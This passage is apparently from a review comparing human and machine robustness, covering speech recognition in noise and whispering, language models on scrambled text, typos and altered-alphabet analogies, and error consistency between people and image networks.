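On clean speech, every system was within about 3 points of the human score. Noise worsened the human score by 9.5 points, Parakeet's by 2.0 and QuartzNet's by 36.4. A small difference on clean speech can therefore become a very large one in noise, and whether networks decline faster than people depends on the network.

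Parakeet and Whisper were trained on huge amounts of varied audio, which probably included plenty of noise but little speech with the distortions that noise-removal software leaves behind. From clean to processed audio, Parakeet lost 23.6 points and people lost 26.1. Parakeet's large advantage under ordinary noise nearly disappeared with these distortions, although it still made fewer errors than people. Processed audio is a better test of robustness than noise alone, because people probably haven't had much practice with those distortions either.

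In *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, Aldholmi (2026) measured errors at four noise levels, so the results are closer to a degradation curve. Listeners repeated Arabic sentences mixed with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft, and could hear each sentence as many times as they wanted before repeating it. The hearing-impaired listeners took off their hearing aids. TurboScribe is a commercial transcription service.

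| Word error rate | +10 dB | +5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind listeners | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Sighted listeners with normal hearing | 5% | 12% | 25% | 40% |
| Whisper | 6% | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| TurboScribe | 8% | 18% | 35% | 50% |
| Hearing-impaired listeners | 20% | 35% | 55% | 75% |

Between the mildest and strongest noise, Whisper's error rate rose by 39 points and the sighted listeners' by 35. Aldholmi describes the machines' decline as sharp, but these two curves are nearly parallel, and the study found no significant difference between the machines and the sighted listeners. Linear interpolation puts the hearing-impaired listeners' speech reception threshold at about −2.5 dB. The thresholds for Whisper and the sighted listeners are both below −10 dB.

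These figures support Lohn's idea of a gradual, humanlike decline better than the Deep Speech 2 table does, but they are not entirely reliable. The study reports an overall error rate of 45% for Whisper at −10 dB, but rates of 25% for commands and 20% for questions, the only two kinds of sentence in the test. The overall rate should lie between those two.

### Why do the studies disagree?

Language explains part of the disagreement. About 438,000 of Whisper's 680,000 training hours were English speech with English transcripts, while 117,000 hours covered 96 other languages. Across languages, Radford and colleagues found that the error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in training data. A result for English is therefore weak evidence about performance in Arabic or even German.

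The type of noise also matters. Whisper large-v3 outperformed British listeners in a steady hiss but lost its lead in pub noise, which varies from moment to moment and contains other voices. Echoes smear each sound into the next. People can also use differences between the sounds reaching their two ears to separate a voice from noise elsewhere in the room, but Whisper receives only one audio channel.

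Overlapping voices may be even harder for speech recognisers. In *Moravec's Paradox* (2025), listeners repeated 92% of the target sentences correctly when several people spoke from different places, while a recogniser mixed the speakers' words together or produced gibberish. This is weak evidence because the test had only nine volunteers and took some of its human results from earlier studies. An ordinary recogniser also gets no indication of which voice to follow.

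Predictable sentences are easier for anyone who knows the language, including a network that has learned from vast numbers of transcripts which words tend to follow which. Hearing tests remove much of this help, but people can do well without it, at least in quiet. In a study that Lippmann cites, they got only 2% of the words wrong in grammatical but meaningless sentences. Predictability can't fully explain why networks sometimes do better than people, since Whisper large-v3 also did so on Patman and Chodroff's sentences, which were hard to predict.

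The choice of listeners can affect the comparison as much as the choice of machine. In another study from Lippmann's review, native English speakers got 2.6% of words wrong in quiet, while Dutch listeners got 7.4% wrong. The 20 participants in de Oliveira and colleagues' test came from diverse backgrounds and had a 4.9% error rate even on clean recordings. A panel of native speakers might have narrowed the machines' lead, but probably wouldn't have eliminated it.

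Familiarity with the speaker can matter even more. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) tested human listeners and speech recognition on recordings of one Czech speaker with a severe speech impairment, counting errors in letters instead of words. Eight strangers averaged an error rate of 118%, so the speech was effectively unintelligible to them. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%. The best of them reached 42%, significantly better than a model adapted to that speaker.

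*Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) reports that changes in speaking rate affected Whisper's errors differently from those of human listeners. A ranking of people and machines on noisy speech may therefore not hold for fast or slow speech.

### Runaway and invented transcripts

Average error rates can hide abrupt failures. Whisper sometimes writes the same words again and again, which researchers call looping. In the worst case that de Oliveira and colleagues found, word accuracy was −2061%. That is a word error rate of 2161%, or more than 21 errors for every word spoken.

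One such transcript can distort the average for a whole test. If 99 recordings have a word accuracy of 95% and one has −2061%, the mean is 73.4%, although the median is still 95%. De Oliveira and colleagues counted every negative score as zero, which would give a mean of 94.1% in this example. They also suggest using the median. Both methods describe typical performance well but barely reflect the extreme failure, so a study should also report how often such failures occur.

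Setting negative scores to zero also made machines seem more like people. It raised the correlation between listeners' accuracy on individual recordings and that of a small English-only version of Whisper from 0.32 to 0.82.

Invented words are harder to notice than repeated ones. According to the University of Zurich, when Whisper recognised only part of what was said, it tended to write grammatical sentences that filled the gaps with completely wrong information, whereas people were more likely to write down a fragment. In difficult conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, which readers can at least recognise as an error.

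Some invented text has a clear source in the training data. Early versions of Whisper added guesses at speakers' names, because many transcripts on the web include names that nobody says aloud. Radford and colleagues mostly fixed this by training the model briefly on transcripts without such names.

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) measured how often 20 speech models invented text. The rate rose with white noise, pitch changes and stretched audio, and had a 0.91 correlation with the size of the distribution shift. Average word error rate was a poor guide to how often a model invented text, since a model with a low error rate could still invent dangerous text and one with a high error rate might invent very little.

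An average error rate can also hide missing words. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, point out that a 9% error rate over eleven sentences could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or ten perfect sentences and one missing. In October and November 2026, they tested eleven current dictation systems, without human listeners for comparison. On English spoken in a quiet room, Zoom's system had an error rate of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had one of 7.3%. When the speaker whispered, OpenAI's rate was 8.8% and Zoom's was 34.7%, mainly because Zoom's system left out 28% of the words.

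Those figures come from one speaker and only 16 whispered messages. A larger test with 107 speakers confirmed that systems differ widely on whispered speech. Four lost between 7% and 31% of the words, and six lost less than 2%.

Such losses sometimes come from software that runs before the recognition network. Many dictation apps first run a small program that detects speech and discards silence. When Mansoor and colleagues added one before Whisper, the error rate on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%, because the detector classified much of the whispering as silence and discarded it.

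## How do language models and people cope with unfamiliar text and problems?

Strong language models lose only a few points of accuracy when a question contains ordinary typing errors, and some can answer questions in which every word is scrambled. Models from 2023 did much worse than people when a familiar puzzle used an unfamiliar alphabet. Researchers disagree about the reason, and about why reasoning models failed on large logic puzzles in 2025.

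### What counts as unfamiliar text?

Most developers of large language models don't publish their training text, which includes much of the public web. So outsiders usually can't check whether it contained a given test question or a close copy, although researchers could make a similar check for CLIP and the sketches.

A shift would be hard to measure even with access to the training text. Image blur can be set to a chosen severity, but there is no agreed scale for how far a recipe is from a tenancy agreement. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, point out that nobody knows the true distribution of text, so every measure of shift is a proxy. They add that researchers who tested robustness earlier mostly assumed a shift without measuring it. Researchers can still compare two collections of text whose origins they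 know, or change a text themselves and see how performance changes.

### LENS and changes in what users ask

Seegmiller and Preum developed LENS, a method that compares collections of text whose origins are known. They took the English messages from WildChat, a set of a million messages that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, and sorted them by date, type of user and place. They then trained three open models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on the messages and replies from one group and tested the models on messages from another. For example, a model trained on messages from Tokyo might be tested on messages from California.

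For each test, they also trained an "oracle", a copy of the same model that learned from other messages from the same source as the test messages. Both models answered 100 messages, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the model with mismatched training lost. Most of the remaining comparisons in the table were ties.

| Training and test messages differ in | Similarity (MAUVE) | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
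|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

MAUVE measures how much two collections of text overlap, from 0 to 1. Random samples of WildChat score 0.96 against each other.

The average loss rate was 73%, meaning that, on average, 73% of answers were worse than the oracle's. This doesn't mean accuracy fell by 73%, because the loss rate doesn't measure how much worse the answers were. It would be 100% if every answer were very slightly worse.

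The distribution shift and the drop in performance both grew with the gap between the training months and the test month. But the average effect was modest. Excluding ties, models trained on older messages lost about 54% of comparisons, compared with 50% for equally good models.

The pattern does not hold across the three kinds of shift. Seegmiller and Preum grouped users by when they first appeared and how many messages they sent per day. The shift between these user groups was the smallest measured, yet models lost almost as often as they did between places. MAUVE may not have captured a difference that mattered to the judge. For instance, heavy users often reused a template, such as one asking for a short reply with no introduction. A model that ignored this instruction could lose every comparison that involved the template.

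LENS had no human participants, and it is hard to say what the human equivalent of training on one city's messages would be. The results apply most directly to small models that companies train for their own customers. They are weaker evidence about the largest general-purpose models, which learn from far more varied requests.

### Scrambled letters

In the early 2000s, a message spread online claiming that Cambridge research had shown that jumbled words are easy to read. No such research existed, so Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tested the claim in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*. Thirty students read 80 sentences in which about 40% of the words had two neighbouring letters swapped.

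| Position of the swapped letters | Example | Words per minute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | could | 255 | – |
| Middle | cuold | 227 | 11% |
| End | coudl | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning | oculd | 163 | 36% |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, although half of them said they hadn't understood a few words. The swapped letters mainly slowed them down. Replacing letters impairs reading much more than swapping them. In an older experiment that Rayner and colleagues cite, replaced letters made reading take two to four times as long and usually reduced comprehension too.

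GPT-4 copes well with scrambled words, although a language model might be expected to do worse than people. Models receive text as tokens, chunks that are often whole words, and scrambling a word breaks it into chunks that the model has rarely seen together. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters of every word in news passages and asked models to restore the text. GPT-4's versions needed 95% fewer single-letter corrections than the scrambled ones. When it answered questions about scrambled passages, it kept 88% of the accuracy it gained from seeing a readable passage instead of random letters.

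Cao and colleagues also scrambled algebra problems, leaving the numerals intact. These are the results when the worked examples in the prompt were not scrambled (guessing among five answers gives 20%):

| Words scrambled | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.9% | 66.5% | 67.7% | 64.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.8% | 49.6% | 40.9% | 29.9% |
| text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3) | 46.9% | 40.9% | 40.9% | 26.8% |

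GPT-4's accuracy fell by less than 3 points, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell steadily towards chance. Both models are now outdated, and Cao and colleagues did not test people.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, tested newer models on GSM8K, a collection of primary-school maths problems. In one test, they shuffled the letters of words, so that "A robe takes 2 bolts" became "A bero tskea 2 tsolb". In another, each damaged word got four typing errors at once: a letter deleted, one replaced, two swapped and one added. Here are the scores of Qwen3-30B, a medium-sized open model, with its reasoning mode off:

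| Words damaged | 0% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters shuffled | 94.1% | 71.6% | 60.5% | 51.3% | 40.7% |
| Four typing errors per word | 94.1% | 48.2% | 29.5% | 12.2% | 1.1% |

Accuracy fell gradually in both tests, but much faster with the typing errors. Shuffling keeps all of a word's letters, whereas the typing errors destroy some. Rayner's readers also found rearranged letters much easier to read than replaced ones, probably for the same reason.

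The broken-up tokens seem to be a minor problem. When Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B undamaged problems one character at a time, it still got 91.4% right. The hard part is working out which word the letters came from, but English makes that easier than it might seem. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti (2025) found that scrambling the inner letters of words reduced performance less than expected. Sperduti suggests this is because few English words become identical when the order of their inner letters is ignored, and pairs that do, such as "form" and "from", tend to occur in very different contexts.

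Zhuo and colleagues describe the fully shuffled problems as almost unreadable to people. That may be true at normal reading speed, but someone with a pencil and plenty of time could probably decipher many of them. Rayner's results don't show whether people could do this, because those students read much more mildly scrambled text and the study mainly measured their speed.

### Typing errors and reworded mathematics

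Four errors in every word is an extreme test. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used more realistic typos, based on keyboard layout, at three rates. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 85.7% without errors to 84.9%, 83.9% and 80.8% as the error rate rose. DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 83.6% to 77.3%. On GSM8K, the highest error rate lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points for the strongest models and by 18 or 19 for the weaker ones.

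On both of these tests, unusual grammar lowered scores more than misspelling did, but on a test of following instructions, misspelling lowered them more. Liu and colleagues used software to rewrite the questions in eight versions, each imitating the simple English of beginners with a particular first language. With no typing errors added, GPT-5.2's MMLU score fell to 73.7% on the version imitating French speakers and 68.8% on the one imitating Arabic speakers. On GSM8K, the rewording lowered the models' scores by about 19 to 22 points. A person asking for help in imperfect English may therefore get noticeably worse answers than the standard scores suggest.

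How much worse the models do on the rewritten problems depends on the quality of the rewriting. It is meant to preserve the meaning, but the answer to a maths problem can depend on a word such as "each" or "remaining", and beginner's English may be less precise. If so, some of the rewritten problems would be harder for anyone. The scores are for models only, so they can't show how much worse people would do on the same questions.

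Rewording a question doesn't always make a model much less accurate. Zhuo and colleagues added background text that didn't help solve the problem before each GSM8K question. With the longest version, Qwen3-30B's accuracy was 93.2%, less than 1 percentage point below its normal score. The added length therefore barely lowered accuracy, at least for that model.

### An alphabet in a new order

Psychologists use letter-string analogies to study how people apply an abstract rule to new material. For example, if *abcd* becomes *abce*, most people say that *ijkl* should become *ijkm*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of these problems.

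Perhaps GPT-3 was relying on the ordinary alphabet, which must appear many times in its training text. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore gave people and GPT-3 problems with an invented alphabet that began *x, y, l, k*. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the number of letters moved, using 2, 5, 10 or 20. If *b* and *u* are exchanged, for example, the change from *abcd* to *abce* becomes a change from *aucd* to *auce*. They also built alphabets out of symbols. Every problem included its alphabet.

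On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse when the alphabet changed, and worst with symbols. Yet when Lewis and Mitchell asked which letter came before or after another in an altered alphabet, the models were usually right.

The contrast was even clearer in a second puzzle, where the solver fills in the missing cell of a three-by-three grid of numbers that follow some rule. The missing cell is normally at the bottom right, but Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position or replaced the digits with symbols.

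| | Standard | Gap moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 scored almost 10 points higher than people on the standard grids, where the gap is in the last cell, but 29 points lower than people when the gap was elsewhere. Unfamiliar symbols hardly affected its score. One possible explanation for the drop when the gap moved is that language models learn to predict what comes next in a text. When the gap is in the last cell, the answer is the next item, but elsewhere the model also has to use numbers that come after the gap.

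Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the letter-string failures were due to difficulty with counting. Using an altered alphabet requires working out each letter's position in a list, which language models were known to do badly. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own programs, and it typically used them to look up the positions. This version did about as well as people, while ordinary GPT-4 did significantly worse. Nearly half of the program-writing version's errors followed a valid alternative rule, as did 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

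This is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve the analogies with the right tool, but it doesn't prove that counting was the whole problem. The researchers told ordinary GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas the version with code could reason at length first. They also ran that version again whenever it declined to answer. Either difference might have raised its score. Counting also doesn't easily explain the results on the number grids, since moving the gap requires no extra counting.

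Someone who only wants correct answers can give the model the tool. Whether the failure means the model can't reason by analogy is a question about its competence rather than its performance.

All these scores come from earlier models. Lewis and Mitchell did not test models trained to reason step by step, and they did not let the models they tested write out any working. The altered-alphabet scores are therefore poor evidence for or against current models' ability to handle unfamiliar problems. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, a review from May 2026, still relies on these scores to compare language models with people.

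*ARCANA* (2026) compares people with more recent models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini, on a related task that involves analogies between patterns in grids. Some answers were right except for a few cells. People sometimes make such errors by clicking on the wrong cell, and GPT-5.2 made errors that looked similar. Counting these answers as correct raised the scores of people and Gemini more than those of GPT-5.2, so the measured gap between people and a model can depend on the scoring rule.

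### Harder problems and less familiar ones

A drop in accuracy on new problems can mean that they are unfamiliar or just that they are harder. Lewis and Mitchell's human scores help to separate the two. Besides changing the alphabet, they made some analogies more complex, for instance by reversing the letters or inserting irrelevant ones. Here is the accuracy by number of added complications:

| Complications | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
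|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 36% | 32% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 27% | 22% | 20% |

People's accuracy halved with the first complication, so these problems are harder, and GPT-4's lower scores on them may not be due to distribution shift. Reordering the alphabet barely affected people's accuracy on the simple problems, so the models' drop in accuracy there is better evidence that they were sensitive to unfamiliar material.

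The human scores are an imperfect control, because a task can be easy for people and hard for a model for reasons unrelated to familiarity. If Webb and colleagues are right about counting, the altered-alphabet task is an example. But without human scores, there would be even less reason to call a drop in a model's performance a failure to generalise.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

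In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once puzzles exceeded a certain size. These models write out long chains of working before they answer. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has

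2ⁿ − 1 moves

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks, 1,023 with ten and 32,767 with fifteen. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too.

A larger puzzle has the same rules as a small one but takes more steps, so making the puzzle larger mainly tests difficulty. It may also involve distribution shift, since written solutions for three disks are surely more common than solutions for ten. The experiment changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

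Critics objected that some of the failures had nothing to do with reasoning. A model can write only a limited number of tokens. If the limit is 64,000 and each move takes ten, the model can list the 4,095 moves for a Tower of Hanoi with twelve disks but not the 8,191 for thirteen. Some of the larger River Crossing puzzles also had no solution, so a model would fail them however well it reasoned.

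The scoring was also strict, since a solution with even one wrong move counts as a failure. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would solve the ten-disk puzzle without a mistake only about 36% of the time, because the puzzle takes so many moves.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a test that avoids long answers by having several leading models write a short program to print the solution for fifteen disks. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, and the models may have remembered the program, which is a standard exercise in programming courses. But it shows that failing to list thousands of moves is different from not knowing how to find them.

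*The Illusion of Thinking* answers some of these objections. After the researchers limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs, accuracy still collapsed for most of the models from three pairs onwards, where the puzzle takes only 11 moves. Neither output limits nor unsolvable puzzles can explain that. In the Tower of Hanoi and a less familiar puzzle called Checker Jumping, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size even when the models were given an explicit algorithm.

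The results with programs and with algorithms are compatible. The models could state a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi but could not carry it out reliably over many moves, even when they were given the method. This is a real limitation for an engineer whose system has to do the steps itself, but a much smaller one if the system can run code.

The critics have a better argument about River Crossing, that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows almost mechanically from the last, whereas other puzzles require the solver to search among many possible moves. A model could make over a hundred correct moves in one puzzle and fail another that takes only 11. This explains why the models collapsed at such different lengths, but they still failed a short puzzle that has a solution.

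The models also wrote out less reasoning on the puzzles they could not solve. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests that they had in effect detected that they could not finish. But a model would also write less if it stopped because the full answer would be too long, so the drop doesn't show whether the models were limited by the difficulty of the reasoning or the length of the answer.

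In a fair comparison, people would have to write down a thousand moves without seeing any disks, as the models had to, and would fail if they made a single mistake. Many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi well would presumably fail too. The models in this dispute date from the first half of 2025, so the puzzle sizes they failed on don't show what current models can solve.

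## Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

People and image networks share some mistakes, but usually fewer than two people share with each other. A network can match people's accuracy on distorted pictures while failing on some that people find easy and recognising others that people find hard. The overlap depends on the network and on how badly the pictures are distorted.

If a person and a network each recognise 80 of the same 100 blurred photographs, their accuracy is the same whether they fail on the same 20 or on entirely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, argue that observers who use the same strategy should tend to fail on the same inputs, so if their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, their strategies must differ. But observers who make the same errors may still use different strategies, just as two programs can sort a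 list by different methods and always give the same result.

### Error consistency

Some overlap will occur by chance. If one observer is right with probability p, the other with probability q, and their errors are independent, the share of pictures on which they are both right or both wrong is

chance agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

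κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This measure is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare two people's ratings, applied to whether each answer was right. It is 1 if the two observers are always right or wrong on the same questions, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often.

Here are two observers who are each 80% accurate and agree on 80 of 100 pictures:

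| | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Expected by chance | 64 | 4 | 32 |

Chance agreement is 68%, so κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Most of the 80% agreement comes from both observers usually being right.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) give κ a more intuitive meaning in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. For two equally accurate observers, κ is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. In the example, copying 37.5% of the answers and agreeing by chance on 68% of the rest gives 80% agreement.

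κ cannot reach 1 when two observers have different accuracies, because the more accurate one must be right on some pictures that the other gets wrong. In one of Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann's experiments, people recognised 75% of silhouettes and networks averaged 54%. At those accuracies, κ could be at most 0.56. If one observer makes no mistakes, κ is 0 whatever the other does. A low κ is therefore good evidence of different strategies only when the accuracies are similar.

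### The same wrong answer

Error consistency (κ) ignores which wrong answers were given. If a person mistakes a blurred dog for a cat and a network mistakes it for a truck, this counts as agreement. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) therefore introduced misclassification agreement, which measures whether the wrong answers match. The paper compares this to an exam, where two students who choose the same wrong option may well share a misconception that their marks alone wouldn't reveal.

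Misclassification agreement uses only the pictures that both observers got wrong. It takes the share on which they gave the same wrong label and corrects it for chance in the same way as κ. The chance level depends on how often each observer used each label. A network that labels every picture "bottle" will match every person who wrongly answers "bottle", but its misclassification agreement is 0 because its answers don't depend on the picture and so match only as often as expected by chance.

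In the example above, both observers were wrong on 10 pictures. If they gave the same wrong label for 4 of these and would be expected to match on 1 by chance, misclassification agreement is (0.4 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or 0.33. One more matching label would raise it to 0.44.

Error consistency is also unreliable on small samples, though less so. With 100 pictures, a measured κ of 0.375 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.6. Klein and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by drawing trials at random from the experiment's data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating κ many times. In their simulations, the range containing 95% of the results was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly as large as the difference earlier work had found between people and machines. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, because κ is especially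 unstable when an observer is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

### From "bottle" to LAION-C

In 2018, before researchers used κ to compare mistakes, Geirhos and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly observers spread their answers over the sixteen categories. Entropy is 4 bits if an observer uses all sixteen equally often and 0 if the observer always gives the same answer. As the pictures got worse, entropy stayed high for people but fell for all three networks. ResNet-152 favoured "bottle" only under strong uniform noise. When the noise scrambled the position of the detail instead, the network favoured "dog" or "bird".

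When the researchers made the networks' choices more random, the answers spread out but accuracy fell sharply, so the bias wasn't just a result of always choosing the most probable category. The networks were therefore failing in a way that people were not, though entropy can't show whether people and networks failed on the same pictures.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann tested that in 2020 with sixteen convolutional networks, an older kind of image network that scans a picture with small filters. On 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.331 between people. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, and 0.080 between people and AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012. More accurate networks were more like people on silhouettes, less like them on ordinary photographs, and no more like them on line drawings or the pictures with combined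 shapes and textures.

The networks agreed far more with each other than with people. The highest κ in the study, 0.793, was between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network with a different pattern of connections. CORnet-S was designed to imitate the visual system of primates and has feedback connections, but adding feedback did not by itself make its mistakes more like people's. Its κ was 0.711 with ResNet-50 and only 0.066 with people.

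Klein and colleagues reanalysed the larger 2021 retest of 52 models and confirmed that people agree with each other more than models agree with people. The most human-like model was a version of CLIP. But each model's uncertainty range overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so claims that one model is slightly more human-like than another are mostly unsupported. The overall ranking was fairly stable, and about 94% of model pairs kept their order when the researchers resampled the data.

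Li and colleagues report κ values from 0 to 0.4 on the more artificial distortions of LAION-C, where the best models matched or beat people. (A caption in the same paper gives 0.15 to 0.45.) They conclude that better models have not become more human-like and that the best ones succeed through "super-human strategies", which probably include using background pixels.

The low values are weaker evidence for this than they seem. No two participants saw the same picture, so agreement between people on LAION-C could not be measured. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement between people is about 0.39 on the older distortions. If it were similar on LAION-C, the most human-like models would already agree with people about as much as people agree with each other.

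A model can also get a low κ just because it is more accurate than people. On the luminance checkerboard, the best model was right 98.6% of the time and the average person 53.1%. Over that distortion as a whole, κ between them could not exceed about 0.03, even if all the model's mistakes were on pictures that people also got wrong.

### Equal accuracy on rotated objects

The experiment with rotated objects avoids this problem. When people saw the objects for only 40 milliseconds, they were about as accurate as the five vision networks. Ollikka and colleagues found that the networks' errors were still significantly more consistent with each other's than with people's, which suggests that brief viewing does not simply make human vision work like one of these networks. The poses that EfficientNet had misclassified were also harder for these networks, but not significantly harder for people,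 even at 40 milliseconds.

All the networks mistook one view of a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, but most people recognised it. Most people failed on a jellyfish that every network recognised. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people who get only a glimpse rely on an object's overall structure, which a jellyfish shares with a lampshade, while networks rely on details such as the pattern on its surface. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on looking through examples, and the researchers note that a proper test would have to vary texture and structure separately.

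The selection of pictures probably exaggerates the difference, because EfficientNet had misclassified nearly half of the rotated ones. Each "human" in the calculation also combined the answers of three people who had each seen a third of the pictures, and this may have made people's errors look less consistent.

### Thirty-one models and four bands of difficulty

Xu and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, using 14 of the 17 picture sets from the 2021 retest. Their 31 models were 13 convolutional networks, nine models that they class as vision transformers, and nine vision-language models, which were versions of CLIP plus a similar model called BLIP. (One of the "transformers", EfficientNet, is in fact a convolutional network.)

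Xu and colleagues divide their scale of human difficulty into four bands. In the reference band, people do about as well as on clean pictures. The near band is moderately harder and the far band much harder. Xu and colleagues ranked the models only in the near and far bands, because there are few errors to compare in the reference band and people are guessing in the extreme band.

In the near band, people tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, and often gave the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues think mild damage can leave a "false lead" that hides what the object is and suggests something specific instead. In the far band, errors depended more on the individual. Agreement on the wrong label fell faster than agreement on which pictures were hard. At 5% contrast, for example, people agreed strongly about which pictures they could recognise, but hardly at all about what the others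 showed.

To compare models across distortions, Xu and colleagues averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement and divided by the same average for pairs of people:

alignment ratio = agreement between model and people / agreement between people

A ratio of 1 would mean that a model's mistakes resemble a person's as much as another person's do. Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like across the two bands. In the near band, they and convolutional networks were both closer to people than vision transformers were. In the far band, vision transformers matched vision-language models, and convolutional networks were less human-like than both. The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and vision transformers, but its abstract, statistical tests and discussion support the order given here.

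Vision transformers tended to be more accurate than convolutional networks on clean pictures, but their mistakes under mild distortion were less like people's. Accuracy may explain part of the change in the far band. Under strong blur and uniform noise, the error consistency (κ) between convolutional networks and people approached zero. If people get half the pictures right and a network guesses among sixteen categories, κ can't exceed 0.125.

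Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other, mostly because models and people got different pictures wrong. In the near band, several models came close to people in misclassification agreement, so when a person and a model both got a picture wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer.

The human standard is uncertain because each condition had only four participants, which gives six pairs. *More Accurate, Less Human* found that agreement between people can also vary widely. In its test of how observers group shapes, κ averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 across 45 pairs of people. A model that scores below the human average may still agree with a given person more than some other people do.

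Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is also unclear whether a model's design or its training makes its mistakes human-like. CLIP differs from most of the other models in both. Chang Ortega and colleagues kept the design fixed and varied only the training goal, from labeling pictures to modeling what pictures look like. A mixture of the two goals gave higher error consistency with people than either alone, so training does affect how human-like a model's mistakes are. Even the best mixture had lower error consistency than large image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which had learned from much more data.

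There is less evidence about today's chat models, which are very different from CLIP and BLIP. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares people's and models' descriptions of scenes. Newer multimodal models made fewer errors of every type, but they sometimes relied on different parts of the picture than people did.

### A warning or an advantage?

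Xu and colleagues treat mistakes that people would not make as a warning sign. A model that fails where people fail is more predictable, because its users can judge from their own experience when to distrust it. Someone who easily recognises a stretcher in a picture will not think to check whether the network has called it a matchstick. The same problem arises when a speech recogniser outputs fluent sentences that nobody said, because a person who missed a few words would more likely leave a gap.

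On the other hand, two observers who make different mistakes can catch each other's. Suppose both are 80% accurate and a third party reviews every picture on which they disagree. The only mistakes that escape are those on which both give the same wrong answer, so the share of pictures that both get wrong is an upper limit. That share is 0.04 + 0.16κ. Here it is for three values of κ from the 2020 experiment:

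| Pair of observers | κ | Both wrong | Only one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks (CORnet-S and ResNet-50) | 0.711 | 15.4% | 9.2% |
| Two people | 0.331 | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 | 5.1% | 29.8% |

On these figures, a network would be a better check on a person than a second person would, though there would be more disagreements to settle. Using one network to check another would work worst. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann similarly note that combining several networks helps less when they all fail together. Making networks more human-like could also make them somewhat less useful for checking people, and Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that it can reproduce human errors and biases.

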